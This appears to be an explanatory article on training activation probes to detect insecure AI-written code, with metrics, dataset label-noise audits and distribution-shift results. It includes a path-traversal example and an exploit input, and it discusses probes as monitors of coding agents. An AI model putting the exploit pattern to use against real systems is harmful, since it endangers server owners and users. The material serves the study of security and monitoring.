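# Detecting insecure AI-written code from a model's internal activations, inside and outside the training data

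## What an internal-state detector of insecure code is

An internal-state detector of insecure code is a small classifier, called a probe, that scores how likely code is to contain a security flaw. Its input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the code. Only the probe is trained, and the language model stays unchanged. A probe differs from a text-trained detector, which is a neural network that learns directly from source code. It also differs from asking a language model whether the code is vulnerable and using its written answer, called the verdict.

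Interest in probes has grown with the amount of code that AI systems write. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, cites an audit in which 24–29% of Python and JavaScript snippets from AI assistants had at least one security weakness. Human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of AI-written code. Static analysers, which search code for dangerous patterns without running it, are fast enough but raise many false alarms.

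### A vulnerability and its fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. The Python function below takes a file name from a website visitor and returns a picture from a folder on the web server. It is modelled on an example in *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, part of the documentation for CodeQL, a static analyser.

```python
BASE = "/srv/app/pictures/"

def read_picture(name):
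    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

A visitor who asks for `cat.png` gets a picture. A visitor who asks for `../../../etc/passwd` gets the system's password file, because the operating system treats each `../` as a step up to the parent folder, and three steps lead out of `pictures` to the root of the disk. The name `/etc/passwd` works too, since `os.path.join` discards the base folder when the second part begins with a slash. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. The repair is short:

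```python
def read_picture(name):
    path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if not path.startswith(BASE):
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

`normpath` resolves the `../` steps first, and the next line rejects any path that ends up outside the folder. Without the slash at the end of `BASE`, the check would also accept paths in a neighbouring folder such as `/srv/app/pictures-private`, a mistake CodeQL warns about separately. The secure function differs from the vulnerable one by one changed line and two new ones. Much of the research on probes relies on such pairs, because the two versions are almost identical apart from the fix.

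These flaws are named in two catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists types of flaw, including path traversal (MITRE's *CWE-22*). A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one publicly disclosed vulnerability in a particular product. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one type of flaw can cause many such vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE 2024 23334*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a case of CWE-22 in aiohttp, a Python library for web servers. When one option was switched on, the library did not check whether a requested file was inside the permitted folder. Version 3.9.2 fixed this. A more recent entry, Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-24486*, describes a vulnerability in file uploads caused by the same behaviour of `os.path.join` as in the example above.

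Records of this kind supply most of the training data. Researchers find the change that fixed a disclosed vulnerability, then label the function before the change as vulnerable and the function after it as secure. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that this procedure produces many wrong labels and duplicates. They built PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, to avoid both.

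### From code to a score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes one vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The vector for `open` in the repaired function can therefore contain some information about the check two lines earlier, which is missing from the vulnerable version.

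For a function of *n* tokens, one layer yields *n* vectors. A probe usually needs a single vector *h* for the whole function, so researchers pool the *n* vectors, for instance by averaging them or by keeping only the last (which layer and which pooling to use is a choice made in training). A linear probe then computes

score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

*w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, *b* shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid converts it to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. The probe flags the code if the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. Training finds the *w* and *b* that bring the scores of the labelled examples as close as possible to their labels,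 1 for vulnerable and 0 for secure. A score of 0.73 can be taken to mean that 73% of such functions are vulnerable only after calibration, a separate check of scores against observed frequencies.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for a related task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper points out that monitoring a model with a second language model of similar capability could double the running cost, whereas a probe adds only a little arithmetic because it uses activations the model already computes.

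A linear probe's simplicity also makes its success easier to interpret. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, argue that a complicated classifier might itself construct an answer from weak, scattered signals, so its success would reveal little about the language model. A linear probe can only measure how far *h* lies along one direction. If it succeeds, the activations already separate the labelled groups along that direction, although the groups may differ in something other than security.

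### Where and when a probe reads

A probe can read the activations of the model that writes the code. This requires access to the model's internals, which is available to its developer and to anyone running an open-weight model (one whose parameters can be downloaded). The most widely used coding agents are closed, so a company that only subscribes to one cannot read its activations. Wiryadi proposes that such a company run a second, open-weight model to review the finished code, and apply the probe to the reviewer's activations. This works for code written by a human or a machine, but it requires extra computation to run the reviewer. It also changes what information the activations can contain, because the writing model has processed the request that led to the code, while the reviewer may have only the code.

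It also matters when a probe reads the activations. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, take the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any code, and train a probe to predict whether the code will pass a functional test and a security test. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes probes that run during generation, one for each type of vulnerability. When the hidden state at the latest token indicates a risk of one type, the system adds a correction to steer the model away from it. But partway through a function, it may be too early to tell. After the line `path = os.path.join(BASE, name)`, nobody can say whether `read_picture` will be vulnerable, because the check on `path` may still follow. Only a probe that runs after generation can use the complete function,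 but by then any flaw is already in the code.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers use several measures to evaluate detectors, and the same detector can look very different depending on the measure. Suppose a probe scores the eight functions in four invented pairs and flags every function that scores above 0.5.

| Pair | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | both flagged |
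| 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | both flagged |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | correct |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | both cleared |

The probe flags three of the four vulnerable functions, so its recall is 0.75. Three of its five flags are correct, so its precision is 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of secure functions that the probe flags. It flags two of the four, so the rate is 0.5.

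The false positive rate matters a lot in practice because most code is not vulnerable. In a codebase of 10,000 functions with 100 vulnerable ones, this detector would raise 75 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend first setting a tolerable false positive rate, 0.5% in their case, and then counting the vulnerabilities that the detector misses. With only four secure functions, a 0.5% limit allows no false alarms, so the threshold has to rise to 0.85, and the detector then misses three out of four vulnerabilities.

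AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a random vulnerable sample scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing gives 0.5. The four vulnerable and four secure scores form sixteen pairs. The vulnerable function scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69.

Within-pair ranking compares each vulnerable function only with its own fix. The vulnerable version scores higher in pairs 1, 2 and 3, which gives 0.75. Pair-correct is stricter because the probe must flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one. Only pair 3 meets this requirement, so the result is 0.25. Ding and colleagues also distinguish pairs with both versions flagged, pairs with both cleared, and reversed pairs, in which the detector flags the fixed version and clears the vulnerable one. No pair in the table is reversed, but pair 4 would be at a threshold of 0.35.

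A detector can thus rank well and still classify badly. Pair 1 is classified correctly only with a threshold between 0.85 and 0.95, and pair 2 only with one between 0.55 and 0.65, so no single threshold works for both. Melo and colleagues call the ability to compare two versions of a function relational and the ability to judge a single function categorical. A monitor that receives one new function, with no fixed version to compare it with, needs the categorical ability.

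F1 also has a weakness. A detector that flags all eight functions has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 as the probe above, but its false positive rate is 100% and it classifies no pair correctly. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on vulnerability detection, gives the same calculation for the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) generalises the point with a detector that ignores its input and flags each function independently with a fixed probability *p*. It gets a pair correct when it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). It reverses a pair with the same probability, flags both versions with probability *p*², and clears both with probability (1 − *p*)². Its expected pair-correct score peaks at 0.25, when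 *p* is 0.5, while its F1 on a balanced set, 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*), keeps rising as *p* increases.

Whether a pair-correct of 0.25 is better than blind flagging therefore depends on the share of reversed pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed share from the correct share to get a net score, which averages zero for the fixed-rate detector at any *p*. The invented probe flags five of the eight functions. Blind flagging at that rate would get 23% of pairs correct and 23% reversed on average, while the probe gets 25% correct and none reversed. Four pairs are far too few to rule out luck.

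### Code outside the training distribution

All these measures depend on the code in the test. When researchers split one dataset at random into a part for training and a part for testing, both parts come from the same distribution, with the same projects, types of flaw and habits of labelling. In use a detector meets other code. Five differences, or distribution shifts, matter most for a probe on code:

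- A new project brings its own names, libraries and style. Wiryadi tests for this by placing each project's code entirely in training or entirely in testing.
- A new weakness type is one that no training example carried, such as a buffer overflow for a probe that has learned from SQL injection and path traversal.
- A new programming language changes the syntax and also the flaws that are likely to occur. Python programmers rarely manage memory by hand, while C programmers do so constantly.
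- Later code postdates the training data. Ding and colleagues imitate this by sorting PrimeVul by date, training on the oldest 80% and testing on the newest 10%.
- Code written by a model may differ in style and in typical mistakes from the code written by people that fills most datasets of disclosed vulnerabilities.

These shifts often occur together. A company that uses a probe to monitor a coding agent today will be applying it to recent, machine-written code from a new project.

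Detectors trained on the text of code scored well on their own datasets but failed on others, largely because of wrong labels, duplicated code and features unrelated to security. A probe has far fewer parameters to fit and uses activations the language model already computes, but it too learns from labelled examples, often from the same datasets. Similar faults may therefore affect its labels, its training, the signal it uses and its threshold, and its score may be unreliable for code unlike its training examples.

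## Wrong labels, duplicated code and the failure of earlier detectors

A detector needs thousands of functions already labelled vulnerable or secure, and labelling by hand is slow. According to *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023), three security researchers spent around 600 hours labelling Devign, an early dataset whose public part comes from the C projects FFmpeg and QEMU. They judged each commit (a set of code changes recorded together) as a whole, not the individual functions it changed. Most larger datasets take their labels automatically from security fixes.

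### From a security fix to a label

DiverseVul, which Chen and colleagues built from C and C++ projects, follows the usual procedure:

1. Collect reports from websites that track security issues, and follow their links to commits.
2. Discard commits that introduced a flaw instead of fixing one. Chen and colleagues dropped a commit if the comment that mentioned it contained "introduced" or "first included", and they read through every commit that changed ten or more functions.
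3. Take every function that a remaining commit changed. Label the version before the commit vulnerable and the version after it secure.
4. Label all other functions in the same files secure.
5. Delete exact copies.

The result was 18,945 functions labeled vulnerable and 330,492 labeled secure, from 7,514 commits in 797 projects. BigVul, an older and widely used benchmark dataset from 348 projects, applies the same rule to changed functions, as do CVEfixes and CrossVul.

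Step 3 assumes that a security commit changes only vulnerable functions, but developers often do other work in the same commit. Suppose the commit that repaired `read_picture` also changed two other functions:

| Function | What the commit changes | Label of the earlier version | Really vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_picture` | adds the check on the path | vulnerable | yes |
| `picture_page` | shows an error page when `read_picture` rejects a name | vulnerable | no |
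| `list_pictures` | replaces tabs with spaces | vulnerable | no |

Edits like the one to `list_pictures` do end up in the data. Chen and colleagues found that the commit had changed only whitespace in 4% of the DiverseVul functions they checked, and in 6% of those from BigVul, CrossVul and CVEfixes.

Other flaws arise only from the way functions work together. If every function that calls `read_picture` checks the name first, `read_picture` is safe without a check of its own. But if a developer later adds a caller that passes on a visitor's input without checking it, the website becomes vulnerable even though `read_picture` has not changed. A detector that receives only `read_picture` cannot tell these two situations apart.

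Secure labels can be wrong as well. A function that a commit doesn't change is labeled secure, but it may still have a flaw that nobody has found. When two commits fix different flaws in the same function, the version between them is the repaired version for the first commit and the vulnerable version for the second, so it can enter a dataset with both labels. Ding and colleagues found identical functions with opposite labels in BigVul.

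### How many labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues drew 50 random functions labelled vulnerable from DiverseVul. They read the code before and after the commit, the CVE description and the developers' discussion, and agreed with 30 of the labels. Of the other 20 functions, 5 contained only part of a vulnerability that spanned several functions, 6 were secure functions that the commit had adapted to the fix, and 9 had changes unrelated to the vulnerability. In another random sample of 50 functions from BigVul, CrossVul and CVEfixes combined, they agreed with only 18 labels.

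Ding and colleagues audited more datasets by checking 50 functions from each, mostly by majority vote among three annotators. *Direction for Detection*, a survey of the field by Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, covers two more reviews of labels, one by Croft, Babar and Kholoosi and the other by Risse and Böhme. The table gives the share of labels each team judged wrong.

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | Risse and Böhme |
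|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 75% | – | 45% | 61% |
| Devign | – | 76% | 20% | 50% |
| DiverseVul | 40% | – | – | 35% |
| CrossVul | 52% | – | – | – |
| CVEfixes | 48% | – | – | – |
| D2A | – | – | 71% | – |
| SVEN | – | 6% | – | – |
| PrimeVul | – | 8–14% | – | – |

D2A labels the code before a commit as vulnerable if a static analyser's warning disappears after the commit. SVEN is a small dataset of about 1,600 functions that experts checked by hand.

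These samples are small, so a 40% error rate among 50 DiverseVul functions is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 54%. The BigVul figure is even less certain, because Chen and colleagues drew 50 functions from three datasets and only some came from BigVul. The published percentages are consistent with 32 BigVul functions, which would put the error rate between roughly 58% and 87%.

The teams also defined wrong labels differently. Estimates for Devign run from 20% to 76%, a far wider range than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues counted a "vulnerable" label as wrong if nobody could recognise the vulnerability from that function alone, and they treated a function that merely calls a vulnerable one as secure. They mention a concurrent audit that accepted the label in both cases. The stricter definition is more relevant to a detector that receives one function at a time.

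To get better labels for PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged the commits behind BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul and applied two narrower rules. The first labels a function vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function. The second labels a function vulnerable if the vulnerability's NVD description names the function, or if it names the function's file and the commit changed nothing else in that file. In the audit, 86% of labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct.

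PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 secure ones. Its more accurate labeling method excludes commits without a qualifying function, so the dataset probably contains fewer flaws that span several functions than real software does.

### What a perfect detector would score

Wrong labels limit the score a good detector can reach. If only 60 of 100 test functions labelled vulnerable really are vulnerable, a perfect detector flags those 60 and clears the other 40, so its measured recall is 60%.

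A detector with a measured recall of 90% must have flagged at least 30 of the 40 secure functions mislabelled as vulnerable. Flagging almost everything would achieve this, but a detector that also clears nearly all functions labelled secure can tell mislabelled secure functions from correctly labelled ones. Neither group contains a flaw, so the detector must have learned something else that goes along with the label, such as a project's style or the kind of function that developers often edit.

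In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) trained CodeBERT, a language model with 125 million parameters, to detect vulnerabilities, and reported a recall of 86% and a precision of 97% on BigVul. By the mildest audit in the table, 45% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable are mislabelled. If the test set has the same error rate, a perfect detector would have a recall of about 55%, and CodeBERT flagged at least 31 of every 45 mislabelled functions. Its high precision shows that it didn't simply flag everything.

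Published scores vary even for the same model and dataset. Safdar and colleagues report an F1 of 91% for CodeBERT on BigVul, while Ding and colleagues measured 63%. Differences in how the teams prepared and split the data are a likely reason.

### Copies in the training and test data

A detector can also score well by memorising functions if the test set contains copies of its training examples. Ding and colleagues found that, ignoring formatting, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes also occur in the training data, compared with 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. Some duplicates arise because developers fixed the same CVE in two separate commits, so the function entered the dataset twice.

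DiverseVul still contains copies because its builders deleted only functions whose hashes matched. A hash is a short fingerprint of a function's text, and a single extra space changes it. When building PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed all spaces, tabs and line breaks before hashing, so that `if (n > 10)` and `if(n>10)` count as the same code. They also discarded functions that had the same hash before and after a commit, since the commit had changed only whitespace. They found no copies of PrimeVul's vulnerable training functions in its test data.

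Hashing misses near copies. Renaming `n` to `m` changes the hash, so both versions stay in the dataset. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that indicates how common such code is. Several early detectors simplify code before classifying it, which can turn different functions into identical inputs. VulDeePecker, for example, cuts a function down to the lines connected with a risky operation and replaces names with placeholders such as `VAR1` and `FUNC1`.

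In a dataset from two real projects, VulDeePecker's preprocessing raised the share of duplicate samples from 0.6% to 25.9%. In VulDeePecker's own data, which includes artificial examples, the share was 67.3%. Variable names in artificial examples can also reveal the label. Ristea and colleagues point out that some functions in SARD, a US government collection of test programs, have "bad" in their variable names.

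A random split causes two other problems that hashing does not solve. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions with one commit, and a random split puts some of these functions in the training set and others in the test set. It can also put the fixed version of a function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set. PrimeVul avoids the first problem by keeping all functions from a commit in the same set, and it reduces the second by testing only on the newest code. Lightly edited copies from different commits can still end up in both sets.

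### Tests on other code

Chakraborty and colleagues were among the first to test whether detectors that score well on their original data also score well on other code. They collected 18,169 functions from Chromium, the open-source basis of the Chrome browser, and Debian, a Linux distribution. About 9% were labeled vulnerable. They tested four published detectors on these functions, both as trained on their original data and after retraining on part of the new data. The scores after retraining are medians over 30 random splits.

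| Detector | F1 in the original paper | F1 on Chromium and Debian, original training | F1 on Chromium and Debian, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| SySeVR | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% |
| Russell and colleagues | 84.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Devign | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |

Across all tests, including a second one on FFmpeg and QEMU, F1 fell by an average of 73% without retraining and 54% with it. Retraining should have removed most of the difference between training and test code, so the original scores must have depended on something specific to the original datasets.

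The fall may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The Chromium and Debian labels come from the same fix-commit rule, so errors in the test labels also lower the scores. The developers of the Devign detector had not published their code, so Chakraborty and colleagues had to rebuild it. The rebuilt version reached an F1 of 57.2% on FFmpeg and QEMU, compared with 73.3% in the original paper.

Ding and colleagues did the same with newer models and better test labels. In their best-known result, the F1 of StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, fell from 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul. Both scores are for the same trained detector, but they should be read alongside a third result.

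| Training data | Test data | F1 | Vulnerabilities missed at a 0.5% false positive rate | Pair-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 96.8% | 0.9% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 89.6% | 2.3% |

When Ding and colleagues trained the same model on PrimeVul, its F1 on PrimeVul rose to 18%. Unsuitable training data therefore explains about 15 of the 65 points that the detector lost. The other 50 points of the loss remain even when the model is trained and tested on the same dataset. Four smaller or similar-sized models showed the same pattern, with F1 scores of 63–67% on BigVul, 2–6% on PrimeVul before training on it, and 20–21% afterward.

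The detector trained on BigVul labelled both versions safe in 97.7% of PrimeVul's pairs. A lower threshold would have flagged more functions but not solved the problem, because the detector ranked vulnerable functions only slightly better than chance. With the threshold set to allow 0.5% false positives, it found 3.2% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 0.5% for random flagging. Even on BigVul, where its F1 looked respectable, it missed more than two thirds of the vulnerabilities at this setting.

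Detectors do poorly on projects they weren't trained on, even when those projects come from the same collection of datasets. Chen and colleagues merged DiverseVul with five older datasets, set aside 95 random projects and trained on the rest. CodeT5 Small, a model with 60 million parameters, had an F1 of about 49% on functions from projects it had trained on and 9.4% on functions from the 95 new projects. Without further adjustments, none of the eleven model designs they tried got above 12% on new projects. One adjustment, drawing training examples equally from every project so that large projects would not dominate, made the results slightly worse.

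### Which fault does the damage

Most of these tests change several things at once. PrimeVul, for example, differs from BigVul in its labels, its duplicates, the age of its code and its share of vulnerable functions. A few experiments come closer to isolating one cause.

Class balance is the easiest factor to examine. PrimeVul has about 33 secure functions for every vulnerable one, so a model can keep its training error low by rarely flagging anything. Ding and colleagues tried to counter this by weighting mistakes on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily during training. F1 rose a little, but at a 0.5% false positive rate the detector still missed around 90% of vulnerabilities. The same approach helped more when Chen and colleagues tested detectors on new projects. It raised the F1 of CodeT5 Small from 9.4% to 17.2%, but also raised the false positive rate from 1.8% to 3.2%.

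Having more secure functions in a test also lowers F1, because it produces more false alarms. But this effect cannot explain the results of Chakraborty and colleagues, because recall does not depend on the number of secure functions. VulDeePecker's recall was 13.6% on Chromium and Debian, whereas its published precision and F1 imply a recall of about 84%.

The effect of wrong labels is harder to isolate because none of these teams trained one model twice on the same functions, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones, and tested both versions on the same reliable data. The closest evidence is StarCoder2's rise from 3% to 18% after training on PrimeVul. But PrimeVul also contains newer code and functions from more projects than BigVul, so better labels may account for only part of the gain.

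Duplicated code clearly inflates detectors' scores, but it is not clear by how much. Ristea and colleagues cite three papers in which scores fell after duplicates were removed, and one in which they fell when the researchers split the data by date instead of at random. Chen and colleagues found that scores were higher on familiar projects than on new ones, probably for two reasons. Random splits within familiar projects put related functions in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score on those projects. Names and habits particular to one project are also of little use on others, which lowers the score on new projects.

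The evidence is most direct for detectors' reliance on irrelevant features. Chakraborty and colleagues used Lemna, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction, to examine a function that the detector of Russell and colleagues had correctly flagged. The flaw was in three calls to `sprintf`, which writes text into memory, but the tokens that contributed most were in the parameter list and the opening of a `switch` statement. The detector had given the right answer for reasons unrelated to the flaw. This is a single example, although Chakraborty and colleagues report similar behaviour in other detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens.

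Risse and Böhme tested the same suspicion systematically. They built VulnPatchPairs, a set of vulnerable functions from Devign with their fixed versions, to check whether detectors can tell the two apart. They also altered functions without changing what the code does, for instance by renaming variables. A detector that responds to the flaw should change its prediction in the first test but not in the second. In a summary of this and related work, Ristea and colleagues report that detectors often fail to separate vulnerable functions from their fixes, and that their predictions depend on particular words and syntax. Training on altered examples is of limited help, because a detector can learn to recognise the alteration itself.

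Ding and colleagues judged only 36% of the labels in VulnPatchPairs correct, so many of its "fixes" repair nothing, and a detector may be right to give the same answer for both versions. Testing on altered code avoids this problem because renaming a variable does not change the correct label.

Ristea and colleagues report that a later expert review by Risse and Böhme found that vulnerabilities in function-level datasets overwhelmingly depend on context, most often on the values a function receives or on what other functions do. For example, `read_picture` is dangerous only if an outsider can choose the name. Better labels and fewer duplicates cannot supply this context. A detector that still scores highly on single functions may be using clues such as the project or the author's style. Ding and colleagues concede that judging a function in isolation may be "asking an impossible question",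 and recommend giving detectors more of the surrounding code.

### Results on cleaner data

Researchers continued to use the older datasets after these problems became known. Ristea and colleagues surveyed 87 influential papers on vulnerability detection, 27 of which used Devign or a version of it. They found no clear upward trend in the F1 scores reported on the three most popular datasets. Newer work has more often used PrimeVul or built new datasets, with mixed results.

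*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) used PrimeVul's pairs to compare five systems that look up similar code or descriptions of vulnerabilities and add them to a language model's prompt before the model writes a verdict. Not all of these systems train a classifier, but their published scores may also fail to hold up on other data. The systems were run with 22 open-weight models of about 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best combination of system and model classified 22% of pairs correctly, and the best results of the other four systems ranged from 12% to 21%.

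Flagging functions at random can reach a pair-correct of 25%, so the 22% is not evidence of skill without the share of reversed pairs. GRACE, running on Llama-3.1-8B, had one of the highest F1 scores, 67%, but a pair-correct of 0%, because it called nearly every function vulnerable.

In a separate test, Kaniewski and colleagues supplied the correct background knowledge directly, so a failed search could not explain the errors. The share of correct pairs was still only 51%. The results apply to fairly small models that examine one function at a time, and are weak evidence about larger models that can explore a whole codebase.

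Safdar and colleagues report much better results with VulGate, a dataset of 236,663 C and C++ functions. They combined and cleaned ten older datasets, added vulnerabilities disclosed up to May 2025, and made about half of the functions vulnerable. VulGate also contains many functions that closely resemble one with the opposite label, often a vulnerable function and its fix. Their best detector, which uses a small language model called UniXcoder-Base-Nine, scored as follows on data outside the training set:

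| Test data | Vulnerable / secure functions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 7,422 / 7,164 | 87.1% | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| Linux, 2024–2025 | 78 / 1,805 | 93.7% | 64.1% | 76.4% |
| Functions written by Claude | 150 / 150 | 92% | 50% | 64.8% |

The comparison by Safdar and colleagues does not support their conclusion that their models lose only 4–6% when they move to PrimeVul, where earlier models lost more than 40 points. The higher scores come from tests on BigVul, apparently with models trained on BigVul, while the PrimeVul scores seem to come from models trained on VulGate. VulGate and PrimeVul also draw on many of the same older datasets. Safdar and colleagues removed overlapping functions, but related code from the same projects may remain. The earlier PrimeVul scores they quote, around 21%, come from models that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, so those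 scores do not measure the effect of moving between datasets.

The largest problem is class balance. About half of the functions in this version of PrimeVul are vulnerable, compared with fewer than 3% in the test set of Ding and colleagues. The precision and recall in the table imply a false positive rate of about 14%. The original test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 secure functions. A detector with the same recall and false positive rate would find about 635 of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flag about 3,500 of the secure ones. Its F1 would be about 26%, not far above the 21% that Ding and colleagues measured for their best model.

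The Linux result is more encouraging. The detector found 50 of the 78 vulnerabilities and raised only three or four false alarms among 1,805 secure functions, a false positive rate of about 0.2%. No detector in the study by Ding and colleagues came close to this. But Linux contributes more commits to DiverseVul than any other project, and DiverseVul is one of VulGate's sources. The detector therefore probably trained on a lot of older Linux code, so the test shows little about how well it works on projects outside its training data.

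The functions written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, most closely match the code that a monitor of coding agents would examine. Three security experts checked them by hand. The detector missed half of the vulnerable functions, and CodeBERT missed nine out of ten. The detector's precision was 92%, but this again depends on having equal numbers of vulnerable and secure functions. It corresponds to a false positive rate of about 4%, so in a codebase of 10,000 functions with 100 vulnerable ones, the detector would find 50 of them and raise more than 400 false alarms.

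## How a probe is trained on code, and whose labels it uses

Training a probe involves several choices, and published studies rarely make the same ones.

### The training steps

Most studies start from pairs of a vulnerable function and its secure version, so they have equal numbers of each. They hold out some functions for testing, and both versions of a function should be on the same side of the split. Melo and colleagues found that following this rule changed AUC by 0.055 when the probe used only the last token and by 0.016 when it averaged all tokens. Splitting a pair between the training and test data can raise the score, but it can also lower it, because the test function's near copy in the training data has the opposite label.

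Next, the researchers run the unchanged language model on each function, either alone or with a prompt around it. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, placing examples of vulnerable and secure code before the function raised the accuracy of one model's probes from 68% to 79%. Cichoń and Dmitruk cut off their input at 4,096 tokens, so their probe cannot detect a flaw that appears after that point.

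The choice of layer also matters. After correcting for code length, Melo and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60 at layer 3 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 0.66 at layer 19 and 0.59 at layer 27. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections* got its best results from the last layer, but it compared layers by how well they helped steer code generation.

Wiryadi tried many combinations of layer, pooling and other settings, and kept the best one for each model. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that the best score is partly luck. Devstral's AUC was 0.85 in the trials used to select the settings and 0.77 on functions from other projects. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.85 to 0.79, and for the other three models it barely changed.

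Pooling then reduces the vectors *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, one for each token, to a single vector *h*.

| Pooling | Calculation | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | *h* = *h*ₙ | anything the model has not carried forward to the final token |
| Mean | *h* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n* | a signal at only a few tokens |
| Max | the largest value at each position in the vector | which values occurred together; long functions also reach high values more often by chance |
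| Sliding-window max | average each run of *k* tokens, then take the max of the averages | a signal much shorter than *k* tokens |
| Learned attention | *h* = Σ *a*ₜ*h*ₜ, with *a*ₜ = exp(*q*·*h*ₜ) / Σ exp(*q*·*h*ᵢ) | a signal at tokens that the learned vector *q* gives little weight |

Suppose a function has 200 tokens, and a flaw at one of them would add 4 to the probe's total if the probe scored that token alone. Averaging over the whole function reduces the 4 to 0.02, which raises a score of 0.50 to only 0.505. Averaging over a 16-token window reduces it to 0.25, which raises the score to 0.56. Max pooling can keep the full 4, which raises the score to 0.98, if no other token has higher values in the relevant entries of its activation vector.

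Real flaws are rarely this localized. Activations at later tokens can carry information about earlier tokens, and a missing check, as in `read_picture`, doesn't correspond to any token.

In Melo and colleagues' experiments, the choice of pooling method changed AUC by 0.117, while the best scores of their eight language models were within 0.02 of each other. Wiryadi's search yielded max pooling for four models and a 16-token window for the fifth. Cichoń and Dmitruk used mean pooling. None of them tried pooling with learned attention.

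The most common way to fit the probe is logistic regression. It finds the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ‖*w*‖²,

where *p*ᵢ is the score of function *i* and *y*ᵢ is its label. The first part grows when scores disagree with labels. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual functions. Wiryadi's search chose the strongest available penalty for all five models, which suggests that memorisation was a real problem.

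A simpler method is to use the difference in means. If *μ*ᵥ is the average activation vector of the vulnerable functions and *μ*ₛ that of the secure ones, then

*d* = (*μ*ᵥ − *μ*ₛ) / ‖*μ*ᵥ − *μ*ₛ‖, and the score is *d*·*h*.

This requires no search for weights, but it does not account for how much each number in *h* varies, so a noisy number with a large average gap can dominate the score. On paired data, *μ*ᵥ − *μ*ₛ equals the average change from the fixed version of a function to its vulnerable version. Anything the two versions share, such as the project's style, cancels out of *d*.

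Differences between functions cancel out when the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same function are compared, but they still affect the score of a single function. Suppose every fix lowers the score by 1, while the scores of different functions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Every pair is then ranked correctly, but the AUC on single functions is only 0.64. Melo and colleagues found a similar combination in real models, where their direction ranked 87–88% of pairs correctly but the AUC of their probes on single functions peaked at 0.648.

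The last step is to choose a threshold. Wiryadi and *A Mixture of Linear Corrections* used 0.5, which suits data where half the functions are vulnerable. If only 1% are vulnerable where the probe is used, a score calibrated on balanced data will overstate the probability that a function is vulnerable. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 on balanced data. Multiplying those odds by the new ratio of vulnerable to secure functions, 1/99, gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. The score would have to reach 0.99 for the function to be as likely vulnerable as secure.

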